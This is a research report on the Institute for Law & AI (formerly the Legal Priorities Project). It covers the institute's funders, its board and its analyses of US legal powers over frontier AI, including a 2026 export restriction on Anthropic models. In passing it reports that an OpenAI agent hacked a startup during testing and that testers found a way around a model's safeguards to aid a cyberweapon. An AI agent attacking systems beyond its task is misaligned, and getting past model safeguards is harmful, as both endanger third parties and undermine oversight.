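LPP also had a financial reason to narrow its work. It was a grantee of the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's longtermist grantmaker. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by September 2022 and had talked of giving up to $1 billion in its first year. LPP told supporters that some of the large effective altruist funders it relied on had cut back. According to ProPublica's data, contributions to LPP fell by 40 percent in 2023.

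There is less evidence that funders steered LPP toward AI in particular. The FTX Future Fund (2022) had committed about $30 million to biological risk and recovery from catastrophes by June 2022, compared with $20 million to AI, so its collapse also removed a large source of money for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was still willing to support LPP's work on both subjects a year later. It then funded a fellowship in law and AI alone, but only after LPP had announced its new direction. Discussions with funders may have influenced the decision earlier. LPP gave major donors and close collaborators a private version of its 2022 report with confidential updates, so the public version may omit some of what it told them about its plans.

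## Who has paid for the work and who governs it

LPP was short of money when it decided to focus on AI, and its finances improved greatly afterward. The figures below come from its annual tax return, Form 990, as ProPublica reports them.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
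| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

The 2024 return is the newest in the database. LawAI says it spent $5.1 million in 2025, two and a half times the 2024 figure, but gives no figure for revenue. About 71 percent of the spending went to staff, and the rest went to events, offices, contractors, seasonal fellows and other costs.

In 2023 LPP wanted to raise at least $1.1 million to keep operating at the same level, but it fell short and ended the year with enough left for about ten weeks of spending. It spent $153,354 more than it took in that year, but its net assets fell by $501,853, and ProPublica's summary does not explain the difference. A correction to earlier years' accounts could explain it, as could the return of a gift. A returned gift is relevant because FTX's bankruptcy lawyers were trying to recover charitable donations.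 They gave a court-appointed examiner a list of more than 1,200, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. Nothing in LPP's figures shows that it repaid any money.

Contributions then rose almost ninefold in 2024, to $7.7 million. Donors may have been responding to the narrower focus on AI, or to the general growth of interest in AI policy at the time. The accounts don't show how much of the increase came from each.

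### The named donors

LPP's early money came largely from funders in or close to the effective altruism movement. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021), lists $135,000 for LPP to hire legal researchers and strengthen its operations.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was another early donor. He used a grant process run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which a panel of recommenders estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. The funder weights the recommenders, a simulation turns the estimates and weights into proposed grants, and the funder can adjust the result. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $265,000 for LPP. The process favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so the grant does not show that the panel agreed on LPP's value. The fund also warned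 that some recommended grants might fall through, but the EA Forum's entry on the organization lists more than $260,000 as received.

These two grants equal more than half of LPP's revenue for 2021, and they were less independent of each other than they appear. The funding round that included Tallinn's grant to LPP also included a recommendation that he give $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund. Oliver Habryka, one of that fund's managers, was among the round's six recommenders.

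The largest early donor was the FTX Future Fund. It had given LPP nearly $1.2 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. That is about four-fifths of LPP's revenue for the year. Together, the Future Fund, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $1.6 million, or two-thirds of LPP's total revenue through the end of 2022.

Open Philanthropy's two published grants from 2023, $170,000 for general support and $75,000 for the summer fellowship, are much smaller. Other entities often pay the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. *Legal Priorities Inc*, a funding profile that the grant-software company Grantable compiled from tax returns, lists the $75,000 as a 2024 payment by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

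The two grants add up to $245,000, about 2 percent of the organization's revenue from 2020 through 2024. Open Philanthropy has therefore funded the institute, but these records do not show that it is the main funder. The total is a minimum, as it is for every donor here. For example, Grantable's list omits the $170,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy announced publicly.

Two other organizations have given money since the name change. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, gave $15,000 in 2024 for research on how to design institutions for global governance. Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, lists LawAI in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* but gives no amount. It also recommends LawAI to other donors, arguing in *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* that lawmakers need legal expertise to write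 AI rules that can survive a court challenge, and that LawAI could use "considerable additional funding". LawAI's *Support us* page sends prospective donors to that recommendation, which is useful but comes from one of its own funders.

### The money from donor-advised funds

Most of the traceable 2024 money reached LawAI through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and can recommend grants from the account. The sponsor owns the money and pays the grants in its own name. Its tax return lists the recipients but not who recommended each grant, and the recipient's public return does not identify its donors either.

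National Philanthropic Trust, one of the largest sponsors, gave LawAI $4,974,689 in 2024, according to Grantable's extract from the trust's return. That figure is consistent with LawAI's own accounts, which show $7.7 million in contributions for 2024. The trust's gift would explain much of the sudden increase. Vanguard Charitable, another sponsor, gave $245,000.

The trust's "2024" is its fiscal year, which ended in June. Grantable's *National Philanthropic Trust* counts 18,583 grants for 2024, and GrantWatch's *National Philanthropic Trust* gives the same number for the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. So the trust paid LawAI between July 2023 and June 2024. LawAI reported only $870,664 in contributions for all of 2023, so at least $4.1 million of the trust's money almost certainly arrived in the first half of 2024. If all of the trust's money arrived then, it made up 65 percent of LawAI's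 contributions for 2024.

The returns do not show who recommended the $4.97 million payment to LawAI, or whether it came from one donor or several. The trust's donors recommended more than 130,000 grants in that fiscal year, according to National Philanthropic Trust's *The 2024 Annual Report*. Its tax return has only 18,583 entries, so one entry can combine grants from several accounts.

The purpose stated on the return does not help, because such labels seem almost arbitrary. The trust labeled the large grant "international" and an earlier $34,000 grant to the same organization "human services". In Grantable's data, a grant to the Idaho branch of the I Have a Dream Foundation, an education charity, has the label "environment, animals".

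At least $2.4 million of LawAI's contributions for 2024 is missing from Grantable's list. The list covers only grants that other charities reported, so some of the money may have come directly from individuals. Neither LawAI's report for 2025 nor its donation page names its donors.

### The board

A nonprofit's board hires the director, approves the budget and is legally responsible for the organization. LawAI's four board members are Winter, Martínez, Freund and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Trager joined in April 2024 and is the only member who did not help found the organization.

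LawAI paid two of its four board members in 2024. Winter earned $192,500 as president, up from $75,229 the year before, and Martínez received $15,390 as treasurer. Freund, then the chair, and Trager were the only unpaid members left to judge Winter's performance and salary. Freund had also worked at LPP and is still a research affiliate. Small boards of founders are common in young nonprofits. Their members know the work well but are less likely than outsiders to question the organization's basic assumptions.

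Trager had ties to the same funders before he joined LawAI's board. The 2021 round that included a recommended grant of $265,000 for LPP also included one of $253,000 for work on AI governance by Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, in collaboration with GovAI. The grants show how small the field was and are no sign of a bargain, since he joined the board three years later.

The board used to have closer ties to industry. The Legal Priorities Project's report for 2022 listed two of its five directors, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, as working at OpenAI. Leung had joined in March 2022, and both left the board in September 2023. Between those dates, LPP turned to AI and American law, and OpenAI would have to obey any rules that LPP's research helped to bring about.

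The two directors could not outvote the other three, and LPP paid neither of them for serving as a director. LPP disclosed both affiliations, and its published plans for 2023 did not favor OpenAI, since they included the paper on whether developers already have a legal duty to evaluate their language models. But a board can influence research by discouraging a project before it starts, which an outsider would not see in a list of publications.

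After O'Keefe and Leung left, the three remaining directors were all founders. The board had no outside member for about seven months, during which the organization changed its name.

ProPublica also marks the organization's 2020 return as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, a category for dealings between a charity and its insiders, but does not describe them. The transactions were probably small, since LPP spent only about $50,000 that year.

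### Whether shared funders narrow the advice

LPP wanted to rely less on the large effective altruist grantmakers that had been its main support, but it thought this was hard for any organization that works on neglected topics. LPP reported that funders had decided 13 of its applications by the end of 2022, granting ten in full and three in part.

That record may reflect the quality of LPP's proposals. It also fits the main worry about shared funders, which is that they can narrow the range of advice by choosing which groups to fund, without telling any researcher what to conclude. Lawyers who believed that ordinary negligence law will deal with AI well enough, or that discrimination by existing systems matters more than future catastrophes, would have a harder time winning grants from funders whose priority is existential risk. Officials would then hear less from such lawyers, even if everyone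 who got funding wrote what they believed.

Shared funding can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Open Philanthropy recommended nearly $3 million for GovAI, Freund's employer, in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. Good Ventures reports that Open Philanthropy also recommended $846,265 for the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which promotes academic work on AI law. Open Philanthropy's *Touro College & University System AI Governance Legal Research* records $19,783 for research by Gabriel Weil, now a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI. The same grantmaker thus chose to support GovAI, Vista and LawAI, though its documented share of LawAI's budget is small. A congressional aide who hears the same advice from all three may overestimate how independently they reached it.

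The public cannot check whether the anonymous donor or donors behind the $4.97 million have a financial interest in how AI is regulated. A donor who owns shares in an AI developer, for example, could gain or lose a great deal depending on which companies a law covers. There is no evidence of such an interest here.

LawAI says that it chooses projects that advance its mission, and its operating principles state that it is "non-partisan" and takes its independence seriously. In its report for 2025, it attributes its funding to "a diverse group of organizations and individuals" and says that donations help it remain "independent of commercial or political influences". The accounts partly support the commercial claim, since very little of its revenue comes from consulting and other services. However, the statement does not mention the influence of philanthropists, and LPP itself had wanted to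 reduce its dependence on them. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the donors are diverse without knowing who they are.

The nature of legal work is a better defense against funders' influence. A memo on what a statute allows has to cite the text and the relevant cases, so an opposing lawyer can show where it goes wrong, whoever paid for it. This makes it hard for a funder to buy a false answer without anyone noticing. It does much less to stop funders from influencing which questions get studied, which is where they have the most influence.

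LawAI also had enough savings at the end of 2024 to survive the loss of any one donor. Its net assets equaled almost three years of spending at that year's rate. But it chose to grow, and at the 2025 rate of spending the same sum would last 14 months. If spending rises in proportion to the planned growth in staff, LawAI will need about $7.7 million in 2026 and $11.5 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is more than it received in its first five years combined, and would be very hard to raise without large donors.

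## What US agencies can do about frontier AI under existing statutes

LawAI's July 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the powers that the US government already had over such models. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and LawAI thought one might be years away. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of the listed powers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

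A LawAI memo considers whether existing law would let the government track who is doing what in AI, or require a license to do it. The government might track or license hardware or model training, and it might also license a model's release. Since a complete system would need new legislation, the memo looks for the parts that existing law might allow.

LawAI deliberately included weak candidates. It estimated how likely the government was to use each power, in words such as "reasonably likely". It did not estimate whether a court would uphold the result, because that would depend on the details, though an official deciding whether to act would want to know that too.

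### How courts limit agencies

An agency has to interpret the statute that gives it power. From 1984 to 2024, under Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's interpretation if the statute was ambiguous and the interpretation reasonable. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, gave an example in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024). A statute let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued when the department applied the statute to motors of one to three horsepower, which they considered too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the manufacturers lost.

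On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, and they defer to the agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive. The motor manufacturers would have a better chance today. A month before the ruling, Bullock expected it to lead to fewer and less aggressive regulations, especially where an agency applies an old statute to a technology its drafters could not have foreseen. Crowell & Moring pointed out in *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024) that the new test is the same for every administration. It limits a president who restricts AI on national security grounds as much as one who regulates it for consumer safety.

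Under the major questions doctrine, an agency may need clear permission from Congress even when a statute's words seem broad enough to cover its action. The Supreme Court is especially doubtful when an agency relies on an old and little-used provision. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use such a provision to make the electricity industry shift away from coal. The doctrine would be an obvious ground for challenging a license requirement for frontier models. A challenge is less likely to succeed against a rule that companies answer an agency's questions, because they remain free to build and sell what they like.

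Congress can largely avoid the Chevron problem by expressly granting agencies discretion. In Bullock's example, a law would let the Commerce Department define "frontier model", and a court would then decide only whether the department had stayed within that discretion. Congress wrote none of the statutes in LawAI's memo with frontier models in mind.

### The powers that LawAI rated most promising

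LawAI put the Defense Production Act (DPA) first. Congress passed it during the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs, and has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" to cover energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Title I of the act lets the president put some contracts ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that meet safety conditions, in effect licensing training. LawAI thought this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the Covid-19 pandemic officials used the power over contracts to get more masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from making anything. A developer denied chips could argue that Congress never clearly authorized a licensing system in a law about production.

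Other parts of the act are less coercive. Title III allows subsidies, and the government could attach safety conditions to them. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved, so developers could use it to share safety information or agree on how fast to scale up training. Section 705 lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration relied on it for its reporting rule.

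Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license before certain goods, software or data leave the country or reach a foreigner inside it. By 2024 BIS had used the regulations mainly to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. LawAI expected the regulations to gain new uses in AI oversight in the near future. It pointed to the "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without the usual public notice and comment. BIS sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

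The export rules generally do not cover published material, so they offer little control over a model that anyone can download. LawAI thought the First Amendment would be the main legal problem if BIS tried to stop a developer from publishing a model. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech in advance. The government might have a stronger case for restricting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, because people can't read them as they read source code.

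The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving foreigners after declaring an emergency that arises substantially abroad. It is best suited to tracking, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to have American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report transactions that could help them train dangerous models. LawAI thought it might also support a partial license, under which a developer would have to pass safety tests before selling subscriptions abroad. But the act exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that its model's weights qualify. It also gives the president little power over an American company with only American customers.

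The president can also set conditions for government contracts, as long as the conditions have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. A standard clause could require contractors to have their most advanced models reviewed before release, but companies that didn't want government money could ignore it. LawAI suggested closing this gap by barring contractors from doing business with companies that refuse the conditions, and thought courts would probably allow it. That seems too confident, because in 2022 and 2023 several federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden when he used the same purchasing statute to require vaccinations for contractors' workers. Conditions on grants would be even harder for the president to impose, because that power belongs mainly to Congress.

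The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices and require them to provide information for industry studies. LawAI's model for using this power was the FTC's data security campaign, in which the agency argued that careless handling of customers' data was unfair. Most of the companies it sued settled by accepting security requirements and outside audits. The FTC could treat the careless release of a frontier model the same way. It would have to persuade a court that the release was likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid, and that the harm outweighed any benefits. This approach works better for fraud than for weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally dealt with.

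LawAI gave the remaining authorities poorer prospects:

| Authority | How it might apply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Closing or seizing data centers in an emergency | No president has used it, and courts may not apply it to AI |
| Review of foreign investment | Blocking foreign stakes in AI and chip companies | It covers only foreign investment |
| Atomic Energy Act | Licensing models that could reveal nuclear weapons secrets | The First Amendment, and the difficulty of proving harmful use in advance |
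| Copyright law | A court order against training on copyrighted works could briefly halt large training runs | Congress would probably step in |
| Antitrust law | Official guidance could let developers agree on safety standards or pauses | Companies could refuse to join |
| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Suing to stop the release of a model that helps people make weapons | The government might have to show that the developer "knowingly" assisted them |
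| Federal Select Agent Program | Licensing models designed for biology | The health department reads its own power narrowly |

Other Washington groups were more hopeful about existing law in 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued that it was the best route in the near term, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, surveyed how agencies could apply the statutes they already administer. The disagreement with LawAI is smaller than it looks, because CSET's case study was commercial aviation, where a regulator already certifies aircraft and can examine their software. No agency has comparable power over a general-purpose model before someone uses it for a particular purpose.

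### Requiring developers to report training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", its term for the most capable models with potentially dangerous uses. The order did not name the provision of the Defense Production Act (DPA) it relied on for this requirement, but LawAI concluded that it was mainly section 705.

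Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent selected companies a survey in January 2024 and announced a proposed permanent rule that September in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

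*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains how the rule would work. Each quarter, a company would have to tell BIS if it planned, within the next six months, to conduct a sufficiently large training run or to build or acquire a large computing cluster. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days, and could send follow-up questions with a seven-day deadline. BIS would have to ask how the company protected its model weights and what it had found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and could also ask about other subjects. A company that did not comply would risk civil and criminal penalties.

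The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the DPA is an emergency statute and the government should not use it in normal times for purposes unrelated to defense production. Bullock replied that presidents of both parties had used it that way for decades, for example to supply California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000–01. Congress's broad definition of "national defense" also makes a lawsuit on these grounds hard to win.

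Opponents have a somewhat better argument from past practice. Commerce had used section 705 mostly for one-time surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994, whereas the new rule would have run indefinitely. Bullock answered that nothing in the act forbids a continuing survey. He was right about the text, but in major questions cases the Supreme Court is suspicious of sudden new uses of old powers.

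The rule's weakest point was probably its purpose. Section 705 covers information for administering the DPA, but BIS also wanted it for "making policy decisions" about AI and national defense in general. BIS did argue that military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software might soon depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether to encourage their development and whether they were reliable. That reason is closer to the act and would justify questions about computing capacity, security and dangerous failures, but it would be a poor reason to ask how a model affects employment.

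Bullock was probably right that most of the rule was lawful. *Loper Bright* would have helped the objectors less than one might expect. A judge would have interpreted the statute independently, but its words "in his discretion" leave much of the choice to the president. The major questions doctrine would also have been a weaker objection to the rule than it is to licensing, because the rule didn't stop anyone from training a model.

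No court decided the matter. Bullock thought that only the regulated developers could probably sue, and none of them opposed the basic idea. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted standardized questions and limits on how the government used the answers. Bullock predicted that BIS would soon adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the government later abandoned the rule. The rule also depended on Congress regularly renewing the DPA, which it had last extended only to September 2025.

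### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

After giving up the reporting rule, the Trump administration used existing law much more forcefully than its predecessor had. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing frontier models. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its next model before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

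The two sides disagreed about the danger, as Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' models could also find.

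Commerce kept the letter secret, but Bloomberg published it four days later, so the legal authority it invoked is known. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

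Neither provision clearly supports such a broad order. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreigner. Both provisions also apply only if there is an export, and someone who sends a question to a model over the internet receives only an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, or at least that the law was unclear.

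Commerce's best reply is that access can transfer the technology indirectly. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States still exempts that version, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

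Rozenshtein found the government's case more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify even if access to the model does not. But the letter required a license for the models themselves and did not list any dangerous outputs. Rozenshtein, who is also a visiting senior fellow at LawAI, agreed that it was far from clear whether remote use counts as an export.

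The order was probably legally sound only as applied to foreign employees who could work directly with the weights. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. Three days later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. On June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which removed much of the reason for a court to rule.

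LawAI's memo was fairly accurate. It described the kind of letter that Commerce later used and explained that BIS could use it immediately. But LawAI expected the First Amendment to be the main legal problem, while in 2026 lawyers first had to ask whether Anthropic was exporting anything at all. LawAI also ranked the DPA first, but the export rules have affected frontier models much more.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, complained in *The Fable Fiasco* that Commerce had imposed the mandatory approval system that the June 2 order disclaimed. The government published no criteria that another developer could follow. Yet Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that private orders of this kind may be the government's only option unless it considers broader safety regulation. According to DW's *US floats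 AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI agent hacked a startup during testing.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) set out LawAI's answer to the gaps in existing law two months before the Anthropic order. It argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. It also argues that governments cannot wait until the need is obvious, because the necessary institutions take years to build.

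Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would give the government more information. Developers would publish their safety policies and report sensitive details privately to a federal agency, and auditors would later check whether developers followed their policies. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if their company had broken no law. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Winter and Bullock also want voluntary security standards to protect model weights from theft, and legal definitions that agencies can update.

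They call the 2024 reporting rule extremely light because about five companies would each have had to email the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every few months. This understates the burden, since Bullock's own account of the rule includes open-ended questions with deadlines of 30 and seven days.

The plan is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They think a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted is still worth its cost if it has a 5 percent chance of helping society through a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. At those odds, a $10 billion measure pays for itself on average if success would be worth more than $200 billion, which is plausible for a change on that scale. But the same argument would justify thousands of other measures, which would compete for the same few experts and for Congress's attention. The estimate also leaves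 out the chance that a measure does harm, though Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive ones.

They worry most that a government will abuse its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they do not propose wider emergency powers under statutes such as the Defense Production Act. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against an American company over its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they note that in a real emergency, one might want the government to be able to take such steps quickly.

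Winter and Bullock also argue that a better-informed government will respond less drastically in an emergency. The June order only partly supports this, because officials had seen a preview of the model and still imposed a worldwide restriction. Besides information, they needed people who could quickly judge how serious the flaw was, and a legal tool narrower than a ban on all foreign users.

### Building AI surge capacity

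LawAI had worked on the shortage of people the year before. *Building AI Surge Capacity* examined how the government could bring in outside AI security experts during a national security crisis. Mackenzie Arnold and Alexandra Jumper of LawAI wrote it with researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, including O'Brien and Williams. They found that the government has too few such specialists and cannot hire outsiders or give them security clearances fast enough. Federal hiring typically takes months, but in a crisis days matter. They treated emergency hiring as a separate problem from filling permanent posts, since a government could improve its ordinary hiring and still be unable to bring in 50 people in a week.

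Permanent hiring is difficult too. CAISI has an annual budget of about $10 million, and Winter noted in LawAI's report for 2025 that Meta had reportedly offered a single researcher about twenty times that amount.

Agencies already have some of the legal powers for a reserve. LawAI pointed out in its 2024 memo that section 703 of the DPA lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more. Section 710 lets them train a reserve of executives for national defense emergencies, though no unit is active and many regard the program as a failure because the government underfunded and mismanaged it. A presidential memorandum now orders the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*. This is close to what the report recommended,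 but that does not show that the White House took the idea from it.

A reserve would have been useful in June 2026, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about what one flaw in the safeguards made possible. But many of the people best able to settle such a dispute work for the developer under investigation or its competitors. A reserve therefore needs strict conflict-of-interest rules and enough academics and independent testers to work without company staff when necessary.

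### Whether waiting favors developers

Radical optionality would require little of developers at first, and some of them like it. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 456* (2026) that he agreed with all the recommendations. Winter and Bullock had previously praised a proposal for private regulation that Clark coauthored. Clark may support the plan because it is good policy or because it would require almost nothing of his company.

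The larger worry is that a government will avoid strict rules, which it can do by doing nothing, but won't pass the laws, spend the money and hire the people needed to build capacity. Winter and Bullock's own evidence adds to this worry. They doubt that the Trump administration will replace the lost reporting rule, note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, and report that a bipartisan Senate bill for testing models is widely thought to have no serious chance of passing. If Congress does nothing, developers will have years without federal rules, and the government will be no better prepared.

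Winter and Bullock argue that bad rules are hard to remove. A lack of rules can also become hard to change, because companies make investments that depend on it and gain more money to defend it. Regulators who wait for better evidence may no longer have the political strength to act on it by the time they have it.

Winter and Bullock reply that stricter measures, such as a treaty against frontier development, have no realistic chance soon, so people who want them should support these modest steps in the meantime. They also expect voluntary standards to fail when billions of dollars are at stake, and they accept that binding rules may become necessary.

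Their suggestion of "if-then" rules would meet the objection better than their general advice to wait. A legislature passes these rules in advance, and they take effect only if a specified event occurs. Congress could, for example, require outside review before release for any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers would face no new burden until a model reached that point, and they could not then delay the rule by lobbying against a new bill. Congress would still have to choose the trigger and decide who determines when a model has reached it.

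## Defining which models and companies a law covers

Every law on frontier models has to draw a similar line, because "frontier model" has no fixed meaning. Without a definition, developers could not tell whether the law applied to them. A cautious company would spend money obeying rules meant for others, a less cautious one might break the law without knowing it, and courts would have to decide whom the law covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, which LawAI wrote in late 2024, sets out the choices involved in drafting such a definition.

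A few words can greatly change which models a law covers, as California's SB 1047 shows. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safety plans. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and after repeated amendments, the final version replaced the second test with a condition that training cost more than $100 million.

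The May version would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as developers learned to do more with less compute, while the final version would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million when the law took effect and the price then halved, a developer could have used twice as many operations and still stayed outside the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and LawAI staff later commented on the group's draft.

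### Who writes the definition and who updates it

A legislature can define the term itself or tell an agency to do it. Statutes are hard to pass and amend, but a statutory definition has the approval of elected lawmakers and can survive some lawsuits that would defeat an agency's version. Agencies usually have more technical expertise and can change their rules faster. LawAI pointed out that a legislature can do both by putting a general definition in the statute and having an agency keep a more detailed one current. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did something similar. It described the dangerous capabilities, told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, and used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the department did so.

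Export controls on supercomputers show what can happen when a technical definition becomes outdated. In the 1990s, the US government defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the unit became obsolete, so raising the limit no longer helped, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

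Even an agency with clear authority may need months or years to change a definition. It normally has to publish a proposal, answer public comments, and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China in October 2023. Congress can also shorten the process in the statute or set a deadline for the agency.

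The wording of the statute matters too, because an agency allowed to change a threshold may not be allowed to change what it measures. LawAI gave the example of a licensing law under which the Commerce Department sets a compute threshold. Ten years later, developers learn to build highly capable systems with little compute, and the department adds a capability test to cover those systems. A company could then challenge the test under the major questions doctrine, and a court inclined toward deregulation might strike it down.

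Congress could grant broader power, but that might violate the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to give away its power to make laws. The risk is small at present, because a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave only details to agencies.

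A law could also use a relative definition, which compares a model with others already on the market. An Institute for Law & AI blog post on relative definitions uses the example of generic drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration approves by comparing them with drugs it has already approved. A relative definition of frontier AI would keep up with the technology without a new rule each year, but someone would still have to decide how close to the leading models a model must be, and that decision could also raise a major question.

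These doctrines bind federal agencies, but state law governs state agencies, so California's legislature did not have to consider the doctrines when it decided how much to delegate.

### What the definition measures

Lawmakers want to identify dangerous models, but danger is hard to measure, so they usually use a proxy, such as a compute threshold. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models tend to be able to do more harm, but either relationship can weaken. LawAI researchers call the general problem "governance misspecification", borrowing a term from technical AI safety for a gap between the goal people specify and the one they intend.

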